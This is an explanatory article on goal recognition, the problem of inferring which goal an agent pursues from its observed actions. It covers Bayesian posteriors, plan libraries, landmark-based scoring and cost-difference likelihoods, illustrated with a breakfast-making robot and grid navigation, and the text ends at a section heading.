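# Goal recognition: inferring what an agent is trying to do from its actions

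## What goal recognition is

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring which of several possible goals an agent is pursuing from some of the actions it has taken. The agent and the observer can each be a person, a robot or a piece of software. The problem arises wherever one party has to respond to another without knowing what the other wants, as in tutoring systems, smart homes, surveillance and robots that work next to people.

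*Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) describes a robot helping Alice make breakfast. She will have either coffee, for which she uses a mug, or juice, for which she uses a glass, and she will eat either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk. She is late for work, so food and drink must both be ready within seven minutes. The robot can save her time by fetching the coffee grounds or the juice, and the cream cheese or the milk, but it must infer which ones she needs from her first actions. She picks up a mug. Juice needs a glass, so she must want coffee. Making coffee and toasting a bagel together take more than seven minutes, so she must also want cereal. If she had picked up a glass instead, the robot could have inferred that she wanted juice, but not which food she wanted.

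The inference works because the rules of this kitchen leave Alice only one feasible breakfast once she holds the mug, and because Levine and Williams assume that a rational person does not knowingly make inconsistent choices. If people sometimes drink juice from mugs, or pick one up only to clear space on the counter, the mug is evidence for coffee but not proof of it. Most cases are uncertain in this way, and most work on goal recognition addresses them.

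### The problem stated exactly

Alice is the *actor*, the agent whose goal is in question. The robot is the *recogniser*, the system or person that observes the actor and infers the goal. The recogniser needs a *domain model*, which describes the possible states of the world and what each action requires, changes and costs. Pouring coffee, for example, requires a mug and coffee grounds. The recogniser also needs the initial state (the toaster works, nothing is out of the cupboard yet) and a list of *candidate goals*. Here the candidates are the four pairings of drink and food, though the time limit rules out coffee with a bagel. Finally, the recogniser receives an *observation sequence*, the ordered record of the actor's actions or of the resulting states, often with gaps.

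Meneguzzi and Pereira, in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, define the task by these four items. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, had added a fifth in 2010, the *prior*, which is the probability of each candidate goal before any observation. In symbols, a problem is a tuple

⟨D, s₀, 𝒢, O, P⟩

with D the domain model, s₀ the initial state, 𝒢 the set of candidate goals, O the observation sequence and P the prior over 𝒢. This is close to the definition of a planning problem, in which a program called a planner looks for a plan, a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to one stated goal. Ramírez and Geffner describe recognition as planning in reverse: part of the plan is known, and the goal is the unknown.

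Goal recognition methods differ in what they output. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) filters the candidate goals, keeping a goal if at least one of its optimal plans fits the observations. Meneguzzi and Pereira point out that a filter may keep every candidate when there are very few observations, and may keep none when the observations are faulty. Ranking the candidates avoids both problems, as does computing a *posterior*, the probability of each goal given the observations.

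The definition in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*, by Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues, assumes that the true goal is among the candidates and that the recogniser does not know which one it is. If Alice took the mug down to water a plant but the recogniser considers only breakfasts, every candidate is wrong, yet their probabilities will still add up to one.

### Bayes' rule, worked once

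The usual route to a posterior is Bayes' rule. In words: the probability of a goal after the observations is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable those observations would be if that goal were the true one. In symbols:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)

P(G) is the prior, P(G | O) is the posterior, and P(O | G) is the *likelihood*. P(O) is the sum of P(O | G) × P(G) over all candidate goals. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

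This example considers only the drinks and uses invented numbers. Alice has coffee on four mornings in ten and juice on the other six. She reaches for a mug first nine times in ten when she wants coffee, and one time in ten when she wants juice, perhaps because the glasses are dirty. One morning she reaches for a mug first. Multiplying each drink's prior probability by the probability of that reach gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for coffee and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for juice. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives a posterior of about 0.86 for coffee and 0.14 for juice. Juice was more probable before the reach, but coffee is now six times as probable as juice.

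The prior can change the conclusion. If Alice has coffee on only one morning in ten, both products come to 0.09, so the same reach gives coffee a probability of one half. Meneguzzi and Pereira found in 2021 that virtually no method used a real prior. Researchers wrote P(G) into the formula and then treated every candidate goal as equally probable, which in this kitchen would put coffee at 0.9 whatever Alice's habits. Meneguzzi and Pereira worry that this leaves recognisers open to deception. A more ordinary problem for a household robot is that it ignores the information it has about the household's habits.

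The prior probability that a person wants juice could be estimated by counting the breakfasts at which she has it. The likelihood, which is the probability of her actions if she wants juice, is harder to estimate because someone has to specify how a person who wants juice behaves, including how often she does something odd on the way. Probabilistic methods of goal recognition differ mainly in how they obtain the likelihood.

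### Neighbouring tasks

Several other problems start from observed behaviour too, and their names overlap.

| Task | Input | Output | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | Noisy sensor data | A label for each stretch of time | Alice is grasping a mug |
| Goal recognition | An ordered sequence of actions or states | Candidate goals, ranked or with probabilities | Alice wants coffee |
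| Plan recognition | An ordered sequence of actions | The structure of the plan, with steps done and steps to come | Mug fetched; brewing, pouring and cereal still to come |
| Next-action prediction | Past behaviour | The next action | Alice will open the coffee tin |
| Imitation learning | Recorded behaviour | A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that reproduces it | A robot that makes breakfast the way Alice does |
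| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded behaviour | A reward function, which scores states or actions by how desirable they are | Hot drinks score high, waiting scores low |

Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial, note that activity, goal and plan recognition have all at times been called "plan recognition". They separate the three partly by what makes each one hard. In activity recognition, such as cutting a football video into passes and throw-ins, the difficulty is sensor noise. Goal recognition is hard because even a clear observation may support several conflicting hypotheses. One task often uses the output of another. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, leave activity recognition out of their survey and assume that the observer can already turn sensor data into actions.

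The distinction authors most often blur is between goals and plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning*, despite its title, is about recognising goals. In *What's the Context?*, a 2021 survey of the field's assumptions, Masters and Vered found several papers that describe the two terms as interchangeable, and they object to this. Anyone who has identified the whole plan also knows the goal, but an observer can know the goal without knowing the whole plan. For example, the robot may be sure that Alice wants coffee but not know whether she will fetch the cereal before or after brewing it.

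A method can predict an agent's next action without considering its goals. Albrecht and Stone give the example of fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player models the opponent by how often the opponent has made each move. Even when the goal is known, the next action may still be uncertain.

Unlike goal recognition, inverse reinforcement learning does not choose from a list of candidate goals. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes it as estimating the reward functions that best explain behaviour, and there may be any number of those. It can still be used for goal recognition. *GRAIL* (2026) uses imitation learning, including one inverse reinforcement learning method, to learn a separate policy for each goal on a finite list. It then scores how well each policy explains the partial behaviour to infer which goal is the true one.

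The word "intent" has several meanings. In a tutorial, Mirsky and colleagues advise, "Don't use this term. Nothing good comes from it." They observe that some philosophers use it to mean a commitment to carrying out a plan, while others mean a belief that certain actions will bring about something desired. Soldiers use it to mean what the senior officer wanted to happen. Technical papers also differ. Levine and Williams define an intent as a set of choices that the human makes within a shared plan. Amado and colleagues use the word for the goal itself, and *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* includes goals, rewards and policies under intention. The best way to tell what a paper means by the word is to look at what its system outputs.

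### Assumptions that change the problem

Two recognisers with the same formal definition can be solving quite different problems because they make different assumptions. Masters and Vered counted twenty such assumptions, many of them unstated. They found that when a paper doesn't state an assumption, the simplest option usually applies.

The best-known distinction concerns the actor's attitude to the recogniser. In *keyhole* recognition, the actor does not know or does not care about the recogniser. In *intended* recognition, the actor cooperates, as Alice would by holding up the mug where the robot can see it. In *adversarial* recognition, sometimes called obstructed, the actor hides the goal or feigns another. Keyhole recognition is the default, and it lets the recogniser take each action at face value, which is safe with a sleepy Alice but not with a burglar who may be hiding his goal.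 Other research takes the actor's perspective. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) models the observer as a goal recogniser so that an actor can choose plans the observer will interpret correctly.

An *offline* recogniser receives all its observations at once, while an *online* one receives them one by one and must give an answer after each. Rerunning an offline method after each observation is possible but wasteful. By Meneguzzi and Pereira's account, the 2010 method of Ramírez and Geffner needs two planner runs for each goal at each observation, so four goals and ten observations take 80 runs. An online method by Vered and Kaminka needs between four and 44 for the same problem. When working online, the robot can use its 0.86 for coffee as the new prior, but it must then score only what Alice does next, because scoring the whole sequence again would count the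 mug twice.

Observations can be incomplete or wrong. Most methods expect missing observations. Ramírez and Geffner allow for them by counting a plan as satisfying an observation sequence if it contains all the observed actions in the same order, even with other actions in between. The plan a, b, c, d, e, a satisfies the sequence b, d, a but not b, d, c, because no c follows the d. A false observation records something that never happened, as when the camera reports a glass but Alice is holding a mug. Many recognisers assume there are no false observations. For example, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that every observed action is accurate.

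False observations are also easy to confuse with inefficient behaviour. In an example from *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), someone making soup picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate, and goes back to the soup. The plate has nothing to do with the soup, but the person did pick it up. A recogniser that must fit every action into the recipe would wrongly reject soup because of the plate. A probabilistic one can give the odd action a low likelihood and still infer that the goal is soup. Researchers have used "noise" for both false observations and inefficient actions. Ramírez and Geffner call one of their examples a "Noisy Walk", though every step in it took place and the walker only failed to take a shortest path. Masters and Vered would keep the word for events that did not occur, because readers may otherwise believe that a method handles both problems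 when it handles only one. A recogniser should discount a false observation altogether, but not an inefficient action, which has changed the world (the cook now has a plate in hand) and shows something about how this actor behaves.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the recogniser sees actions or only their results. A mug that was not on the counter a minute ago is weaker evidence than the sight of Alice putting it there, because the robot cannot tell whether anyone put it there on purpose.

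Finally, most methods assume one goal that stays fixed. Several goals in no particular order can often be combined into one, as with "coffee and cereal" above, but an ordered series of sub-goals cannot. A goal that changes is even harder to handle. If Alice puts the mug back and takes a glass, a recogniser built for a fixed goal has to explain both actions by the same breakfast. Baker and colleagues, working in cognitive science, modelled changing goals in 2005, but Masters and Vered reported in 2021 that the idea had not been widely adopted. In 2026, Mirsky and colleagues still listed actors with more than one goal among the open challenges.

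### Measuring a recogniser

Researchers usually test a recogniser by generating a plan for a hidden goal, showing the recogniser part of it, and checking its answer. *Accuracy* is the share of problems in which the true goal is ranked first, alone or tied with other goals, so ties can raise it. *Spread* is the average number of goals ranked first.

In Ramírez and Geffner's Block Words problems, an actor stacks six lettered blocks into a tower that spells one of 20 words. After observing 10% of the plan, or one action in a plan of about ten steps, their method with an optimal planner had an accuracy of 1, meaning that the correct word was always among those it ranked first. A recogniser that always returned all 20 words would also have an accuracy of 1. The method's spread, the average number of words tied for first, was six, so if asked to name one word, it would have been right about one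 time in six. As the observed share rose to 30, 50, 70 and 100%, accuracy stayed at 1 while spread fell to 3.25, 2.23, 1.27 and 1.13.

One remedy is to divide accuracy by spread, as *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) does. The ratio lowers the score when goals tie, but it can also hide the difference that matters most to a user. With 50% of the actions observed, the optimal planner had an accuracy of 1 and a spread of 2.23, which gives a ratio of 0.45. A faster, greedy planner on the same problems had an accuracy of 0.54 and a spread of 1.23, which gives 0.44. The first recogniser always included the right word in a short list, while the second usually named a single word and was wrong almost half the time. The short list is more useful to a robot that can fetch both the coffee grounds and the juice, so it is better to report accuracy and spread separately.

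Even the meaning of "accuracy" varies slightly between papers. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines it in words as above, but its formula adds correct acceptances to correct rejections and divides by the total. Applied goal by goal to a problem with 20 words, six of them tied, including the true one, that formula gives 15 out of 20, or 0.75, while the verbal definition gives 1.

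The *percentage of the plan observed* measures how much evidence the recogniser had. Common test levels are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100%. Experimenters sample actions from throughout the plan, not just its opening, so the percentage does not show how early in the plan those actions occurred. Even a small sample may include an action from near the end, which may reveal far more than the first three.

The two evaluations just described, by Ramírez and Geffner and by Pereira and colleagues, measure accuracy, spread and running time, but not *calibration*, which is how well stated probabilities match how often the goals turn out to be true. When a calibrated recogniser gives a goal a probability of 0.86, that goal is true 86% of the time. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, lists the standard tests. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence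 and compares each bin's confidence with its actual success rate. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a prediction of 0.86 for coffee gives a score of 0.02 if Alice drinks coffee and 0.74 if she drinks juice. Calibration alone is not enough, because a robot that ignored Alice and announced 0.4 for coffee every morning would be perfectly calibrated if she drank coffee on 40% of mornings, but useless. It still matters, because a robot that acts only when it is 90% sure needs its 90% predictions to be right about 90% of the time.

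### From 1978 to 2009

Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson named the problem in *The plan recognition problem* (1978). They asked how to infer an actor's goal from a sequence of actions and organise the actions into a plan. Their system, BELIEVER, was a psychological theory of how human observers understand what others do. For the next decade, the work remained split among separate fields. Kautz (1991) lists work in story understanding, psychology, language interpretation and computer interfaces, nearly all of it tied to a single domain. Kautz and James Allen had offered a general account in 1986, using cooking as the example. It relied on a plan library, a stock of known ways to reach each goal. During the 1990s, others treated recognition as parsing, as one parses a sentence, or as inference in Bayesian networks, and applied it to drivers choosing lanes and people using software. Planning research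 developed separately until 2009, when Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a planner that generated plans for each candidate goal from a domain model. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum in cognitive science and Pattison and Long in planning also began using domain models for recognition at about the same time. Masters and Vered call the three origins independent, but Meneguzzi and Pereira write that Ramírez and Geffner borrowed the idea from Baker and colleagues.

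## Matching actions to known plans and necessary steps

An observed action supports a goal when it is part of some way of achieving that goal. For example, Alice getting a mug supports the goal of making coffee. A recogniser can find which actions belong to a goal by looking them up in a plan library, which lists the known ways of achieving each goal, or by using a domain model to compute the steps that every plan for the goal must include.

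### Plan libraries

A plan library breaks each goal down into steps, and those into smaller steps, until it reaches actions that the recogniser can observe. A very small library for Alice's kitchen might contain:

- Coffee, plain: fetch mug, brew
- Coffee, sweet: fetch mug, fetch spoon, brew
- Cereal: fetch spoon, fetch bowl, pour

Suppose Alice fetches a mug and then a spoon. Making sweet coffee would explain both actions, but so would making plain coffee and having cereal. One early approach reversed the library's rules, so that "sweet coffee involves a spoon" became "a spoon may mean sweet coffee". Kautz warns that such reversed rules produce a huge number of possible plans.

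In *Generalized Plan Recognition*, Kautz and Allen (1986) narrow the possible explanations by accepting only the smallest set of top-level goals that accounts for every observed action. For the mug and the spoon, that set is coffee alone. If Alice then fetches a bowl, coffee no longer accounts for every action, so the smallest set becomes coffee and cereal.

This rule needs no probabilities, so it is easy to apply but sometimes plainly wrong. If Alice takes sugar one morning in fifty but eats cereal every other morning, the spoon is probably for cereal, but the rule still gives coffee alone because that is the smallest set.

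### Weighing the explanations

PHATT, a system by Geib and Goldman (2003, 2009), keeps all the explanations and gives each one a weight. An explanation is a set of plans that together account for the observed actions. *On plan recognition and parsing* (Maraist, Geib and Goldman) describes how PHATT builds explanations one observation at a time. A new action may continue a plan already under way or begin a new one. If it could do either, PHATT copies the explanation and extends one copy each way. Because a new plan can begin at any point, PHATT can follow someone who starts making coffee, starts preparing cereal, and then goes back to the coffee.

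Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, give a weighting formula very similar to PHATT's. In simplified form:

weight = (prior of each goal) × (probability of each method chosen) × (1 / number of next steps open, for each observed action)

In the example, coffee still has a prior of 0.4, cereal has a prior of 0.5, and Alice takes sugar half the time. Three explanations fit the mug and the spoon.

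| Explanation | Goals | Method | Next steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet coffee | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1 × 1 | 0.200 |
| Plain coffee and cereal | 0.4 × 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.025 |
| Sweet coffee and cereal, with this spoon for the cereal | 0.4 × 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.025 |

The next-step factors in the middle row are each 1/2 because a person making plain coffee and cereal could have started with the mug or the spoon, and after the mug could have brewed the coffee or fetched the spoon. A person making only sweet coffee had just one possible action at each of these steps.

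The probability of a goal is the total weight of the explanations that include it, divided by the total weight of all explanations. Coffee has a probability of 1 and cereal has 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. If Alice takes sugar only one morning in fifty, the three weights become 0.008, 0.049 and 0.001, and the probability of cereal rises to 0.86. This corrects the smallest-set rule's mistake, provided someone has supplied the one-in-fifty figure. To reduce computation, Geib and colleagues' own implementation treated all methods as equally probable, and all next steps too, instead of using such figures.

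The 0.2 for cereal is the probability that Alice has already started on her cereal, because an explanation includes a goal only once some observed action belongs to it. This is why the figure is below the prior of 0.5, even though a spoon is hardly evidence against cereal. A robot deciding whether to fetch the milk would instead need the probability that she is going to eat any cereal.

### Plans as sentences

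Building explanations in this way resembles parsing, with actions in place of words and a goal in place of a sentence. However, Maraist and colleagues point out that people interleave their tasks but not their sentences, and that standard parsers are usually built to take one complete sentence at a time. Word order also matters more than the order of many household steps. An ordinary grammar needs a separate rule for each permitted order, so it would need 120 rules for five steps that can come in any order. Plan libraries avoid this by recording only the orderings that matter.

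The number of explanations can grow exponentially, and it grows fastest when steps can come in any order. Geib and colleagues tested this on a library of 100 goals with plans of nine actions each. PHATT took 41 milliseconds on average when the order was fixed, but had not finished after several minutes when the steps could come in any order. Their own system, Yappr, took 7 milliseconds and just under 16 seconds respectively. It has less to copy because it stores only the steps still to come in each plan, not the whole tree of steps and sub-steps. However, Yappr still has to consider as many explanations as PHATT, and it has to rebuild the missing structure if a user asks which method the actor is using.

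Pantůčková and Barták used an Earley parser, a standard algorithm for context-free grammars, to recognise plans whose steps have a fixed order. It was significantly faster than an earlier recogniser that parsed from the individual actions upwards.

Faster parsing does not reduce the work of writing the plan library. Someone has to list every goal and every way of reaching it, usually by hand, and start again for the next kitchen. People also do things that nobody listed. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990), a thesis, objected that most recognisers relied on a complete set of stored plans and failed on a new one. It proposed supplying new planning information on demand. Geib and colleagues use a simpler remedy and let any action count as a possible goal in its own right. If Alice fetches a mug to water a plant, and the library has no such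 plan, the recogniser can keep running by treating fetching the mug as her goal, but it has not recognised her actual goal.

### Steps that no plan can avoid

A *landmark* is a fact or action that must occur in every plan that achieves a given goal. For example, even an unfamiliar way of making coffee ends with coffee in a mug. A recogniser that looks for landmarks therefore doesn't need a list of plans.

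*Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) extracts landmarks with an algorithm that Hoffmann and colleagues designed for planners, which works backwards from the goal. Suppose the goal is to have coffee in the mug, only pouring can put it there, and pouring always requires brewed coffee and a mug in hand. Both facts then become candidate landmarks. To test "mug in hand", the algorithm deletes every action that would bring it about and checks whether the goal is still reachable. If it isn't, the fact is a landmark. The algorithm then identifies what brewed coffee requires, and continues until it reaches facts that hold at the start.

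The program runs the test in a simplified world where no action undoes anything, so a coffee tin is still full after Alice empties it. This makes the test fast, and it is safe because a goal that is out of reach in the simplified world is also out of reach in the real one. However, the program may miss some landmarks. Finding all of them is, in the worst case, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists.

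The recogniser can now count how many of a goal's landmarks the actor has achieved. The *completion score* is the number achieved divided by the number required. Suppose that the program finds these landmarks for the two drinks:

- Coffee: cupboard open, mug in hand, grounds out, coffee brewed, coffee in mug
- Juice: cupboard open, glass in hand, carton out, juice in glass

Alice opens the cupboard and takes a mug. Coffee scores 2/5 = 0.40 and juice scores 1/4 = 0.25.

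The open cupboard raises both scores, although it doesn't help distinguish coffee from juice. The *uniqueness score* reduces its influence by weighting each landmark by one over the number of candidate goals that share it. The cupboard counts for 1/2 and every other landmark for 1. Coffee now scores 1.5 / 4.5 = 0.33 and juice 0.5 / 3.5 = 0.14, so coffee's lead grows from 0.15 to 0.19.

Neither score works very well before Alice takes the mug. With only the cupboard open, the completion scores are 0.20 for coffee and 0.25 for juice, and the uniqueness scores are 0.11 and 0.14. Juice scores higher on both only because it has fewer landmarks, so one achieved landmark is a larger share of them.

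*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* refines the completion score for goals with several parts by computing the ratio for each part and averaging the results. In the paper's example, an actor rearranges blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD, and the two observed moves take block E off A and put it on D. The words score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 by the plain ratio, and 0.66, 0.54 and 0.58 by the average over parts, so RED stays first but SAD overtakes BED.

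Landmarks also help fill gaps in the observations. If the program uses the rule that the grounds must be out before the coffee is brewed, it can count both steps as done after detecting only the brewed coffee.

### Fast, but not a probability

The program extracts the landmarks once for each goal. For each new observation, it then only checks whether the action's requirements and effects include any landmarks, so it does no planning while the actor is moving. With four goals and ten observations, it performs four extractions, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method runs a planner 80 times.

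A completion score of 0.40 means that Alice has achieved two fifths of coffee's landmarks, not that she wants coffee with a probability of 0.40. Dividing the two drinks' scores by their sum, 0.65, would make them add up to one but would not turn them into probabilities, because the calculation uses neither a likelihood nor a prior. Knowing that Alice drinks juice on most mornings would therefore not change the scores.

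The completion score also never falls as observations arrive. If Alice puts the mug back and takes a glass, the score for juice rises to 0.50 and the score for coffee stays at 0.40. The posterior probability of coffee, by contrast, would normally drop. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that they do not deal with probabilities, but call their scores a good proxy for the posterior. Without a calibration test, their results support using the scores to rank goals, but not to decide how sure a robot should be about a goal.

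If the recogniser sees the whole plan without errors, the completion score always ranks the true goal first, alone or tied, provided that no candidate goal contains another. If "coffee" and "coffee and cereal" are both candidates, "coffee" will tend to rank first until Alice has made good progress on the cereal.

### Results in fifteen domains

Pereira and colleagues tested the scores on thousands of problems in 15 planning domains, including parcel delivery, lifts, a student's day on campus and attacks on computer servers. The recognisers received between 10% and 100% of each plan. They could return either the top-scoring goal alone or every goal within 0.1 or 0.2 of the top score.

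The table compares the completion score with a fast version of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method, which estimates plans instead of computing them in full. Each cell gives accuracy, then spread. The blocks problems had 20 candidate goals, and the dock problems, in which cranes and robots move containers, had about seven.

| Domain and share of plan observed | Completion score, top only | Completion score, margin 0.2 | Ramírez and Geffner, 2009 |
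|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 10% | 40%, 1.05 | 86%, 8.92 | 87%, 7.84 |
| Blocks, 50% | 65%, 1.09 | 99%, 6.11 | 98%, 2.63 |
| Blocks, 100% | 100%, 1.09 | 100%, 2.51 | 100%, 1.46 |
| Dock, 10% | 37%, 1.09 | 94%, 5.83 | 83%, 4.21 |
| Dock, 50% | 67%, 1.00 | 100%, 3.92 | 73%, 2.27 |
| Dock, 100% | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 2.50 | 68%, 1.67 |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that with a margin of 0.2 their scores are more accurate than nearly all the alternatives, though they sometimes return more candidate goals. Halfway through a blocks plan, the landmark and planner-based methods both almost always included the right word, but the landmark method returned six words and the planner-based method fewer than three. The landmark method did better on the dock problems, and clearly better once it had seen the whole plan. Plans for those problems run to about 52 actions, and the planner-based method became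 less accurate as the plans got longer.

The difference in speed is much clearer. Computing the landmark scores never took more than about 0.7 seconds, including landmark extraction. With half of a dock plan observed, the completion score took 0.56 seconds, the 2009 method 4.5 seconds, and the 2010 method about 25 minutes.

Landmarks can also serve as a quick filter that discards unlikely goals before a slower method runs. On blocks plans with half the actions observed, a filter with a margin of 0.1 cut the 2009 method's time from 2.5 seconds to 1.0 and its spread from 2.63 to 1.42. It also cut accuracy from 98% to 87%, because it sometimes discarded the true goal. When Pereira and colleagues put the same filter before the 2010 method on dock plans with half the actions observed, the spread was 0.62. An average below one means that many runs returned no goal, probably because they hit the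 20-minute time limit. The method's low reported accuracy may therefore be partly due to its slowness.

Of the two landmark scores, completion was accurate more often but returned more goals. With 10% of a dock plan observed and a margin of 0.1, completion was 86% accurate with a spread of 4.32 goals, while uniqueness was 70% accurate with a spread of 3.07.

Landmark methods had mixed results with false observations, even though an invented action that touches no landmark doesn't change the scores. Pereira and colleagues added two false observations to each problem in four domains. With half of the plan observed in the server-attack domain, the completion score with no margin was right 83% of the time and the 2009 method 96%. In a grid domain, the completion score was right 86% of the time and the 2009 method only 4%. The 4% is hard to interpret because the method reportedly returned 8.06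 of 8.3 candidates on average, and a list that long could not have left out the true goal so often.

### Where landmarks run out

The most common difficulty is recognizing a goal from only the first few actions. A tenth of a blocks plan is about two actions, which may include no landmark that distinguishes the candidate words. With so few actions, the top-scoring goal was right only 40% of the time. Accepting goals within a wider margin of the top score includes the true goal more often, but mainly because it returns many other goals too.

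Some goals have few landmarks, however long the recogniser watches. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, the program found few landmarks for each goal. With 30% of the plan observed, the completion score's top choice was right 57% of the time. Similarly, if Alice sometimes drank juice from a mug in the kitchen example, neither the mug nor the glass would be a landmark for juice, because she could use the other. "A mug or a glass" would still be necessary, and landmark programs can find such alternatives, but these two scores don't count them.

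Landmarks also don't measure how directly the actor is moving. Once Alice has the mug, coffee stays at 0.40 whether she walks towards the coffee tin or away from it. To treat the detour as evidence, a recogniser has to account for the extra effort it takes.

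## Scoring goals by the extra cost of the observed actions

Suppose Alice takes a mug, walks to the window, and then opens the coffee tin. The walk to the window is wasted effort if she wants coffee, but not if she wants to water the plant on the sill. A planner can measure the waste for each candidate goal by comparing the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal with the lowest-cost plan that reaches it through the observed actions. The cost may be in steps, metres, minutes or any other unit that the domain model assigns to actions.

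### Keeping only the cheapest plans

Write c(G) for the cost of an optimal plan for goal G, meaning the cheapest one, and c(G, O) for the cost of the cheapest plan that also contains the observation sequence O. The rule that Ramírez and Geffner proposed in 2009 keeps a goal when

c(G, O) = c(G)

A goal remains a candidate only if the observed actions add nothing to the cost of reaching it. A single inefficient step can therefore eliminate every candidate. If no optimal plan for any of the goals contains that step, c(G, O) is greater than c(G) for all of them, and the recogniser returns an empty list. Later actions cannot restore a goal, however direct they are, because O still contains the inefficient step.

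Ordinary behaviour can cause this. *Plan recognition with unreliable observations*, a patent, gives the example of someone who takes coffee with milk and sugar. If the goal is just "coffee", the optimal plan is to drink it black, so fetching the milk is enough to rule that goal out.

The "Noisy Walk" example of Ramírez and Geffner shows the same failure on an 11 by 11 grid. An actor starts in the middle of the bottom row, with six candidate destinations, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2. The actor walks to E, but not by a shortest path. The 2009 rule rejects all six destinations, including E.

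### The cost difference

In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner replaced this test with a score. For each goal, they compare the cheapest plan that contains the observations with the cheapest plan that does not:

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

A plan counts as "not O" if it leaves out at least one observed action or puts them in a different order, even if it contains most of them. Suppose G is the actor's goal. If Δ is positive, the observed actions made reaching G cost more than necessary. If Δ is zero, the actor could have reached G at the same cost with a "not O" plan. If Δ is negative, any "not O" plan would have cost more.

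An ordinary planner can find both costs because the observations can be written into the planning problem. Suppose the robot has seen Alice fetch a mug and then the coffee grounds. The program gives each action an extra effect. Fetching the mug makes a marker fact, M1, true. Fetching the grounds makes a second marker, M2, true, but only if M1 is already true. Any plan that ends with M2 true must therefore contain both actions in the observed order. The planner then finds the lowest-cost plan for "coffee and M2" and the lowest-cost plan for "coffee and not M2".

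To turn the two costs into a likelihood, Ramírez and Geffner assume that cheaper behaviour is more probable, following a rule from physics called the Boltzmann distribution:

P(O | G) = k × exp(−β c(G, O))

P(not O | G) = k × exp(−β c(G, not O))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β states how strongly the actor prefers cheaper plans. With β = 1, each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. The actor either produces the observations or does not, so the two probabilities must add up to one, which fixes k. Substituting for k and simplifying gives

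P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

With β = 1, a Δ of zero gives a likelihood of 0.5, a Δ of 2 gives 0.12, and a Δ of −2 gives 0.88. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the priors.

On the grid, after the actor's sixth step, the lowest-cost route to A that includes the observed path costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. The lowest-cost route to A that does not include it costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. The difference, Δ, is about 3.17 for A. For C it is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. With β = 1, the likelihoods are about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C. If these were the only two candidates and had equal priors, C would have a posterior of 0.88. With all six candidates, the leading goals are A, B and C until step 3, C and D after step 7, and E alone after step 11. E is the true goal, so the method identifies it despite the wasted steps, but only after most of the walk.

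The choice of β affects how strongly these results favour one goal over another. With β = 0.1, the likelihoods become 0.42 for A and 0.48 for C, and C's posterior against A alone drops from 0.88 to 0.53. The best value also depends on the unit of cost. Measuring a walk in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every Δ by 100, so β has to be 100 times smaller to give the same probabilities. The formula also assumes that the actor and the recogniser assign the same costs to actions. If Alice likes to look out of the window, the recogniser may count her walk there as an extra cost when she does not.

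### Goals that require the observations

Comparing c(G, O) with c(G, not O) rather than c(G) matters when the actor has no equally good alternative to the observed actions. Suppose an actor on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically and starts by moving straight up. Goal M is directly ahead, and goals L and R are ahead to the left and right. The move fits an optimal path to each goal, so the 2009 rule keeps all three. But an actor going to L or R could have started by moving sideways at no extra cost, while one going to M would have needed a path two steps longer. Δ is therefore 0 for L and R and −2 for M. With β = 1 and equal priors, the posterior is 0.47 for M and 0.27 for each of the other two.

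This is sensible, since the upward move is more likely if the goal is M than if it is L or R. It also means that the true goal may not rank first even when the actor behaves perfectly, because another goal may leave the actor less choice of actions.

The formula does not account for how many alternative plans there are. Suppose that a goal has four lowest-cost plans and only one of them contains the observed actions. If the actor is equally likely to follow any of the four, the likelihood should be 0.25. The formula gives 0.5, because the best plan with the observations has the same cost as the best plan without them, so Δ is zero. Ramírez and Geffner point this out. An exact likelihood would add up the probabilities of all the plans that contain O, but they use only the lowest-cost plan with O and the lowest-cost plan without it. They consider this reasonable when low-cost plans are much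 more probable than high-cost ones and the best plans with and without O are unique or differ in cost.

Grids often violate those conditions. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, add an obstacle to the example so that L has only two optimal paths, while R still has 3,003. One of the two paths to L passes through the cell five cells straight up from the start, but only 252 of the 3,003 paths to R do. If the recogniser has seen the actor in that cell, the likelihoods should be about 0.50 for L and 0.08 for R, but the formula gives 0.5 for both.

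### Accuracy and time

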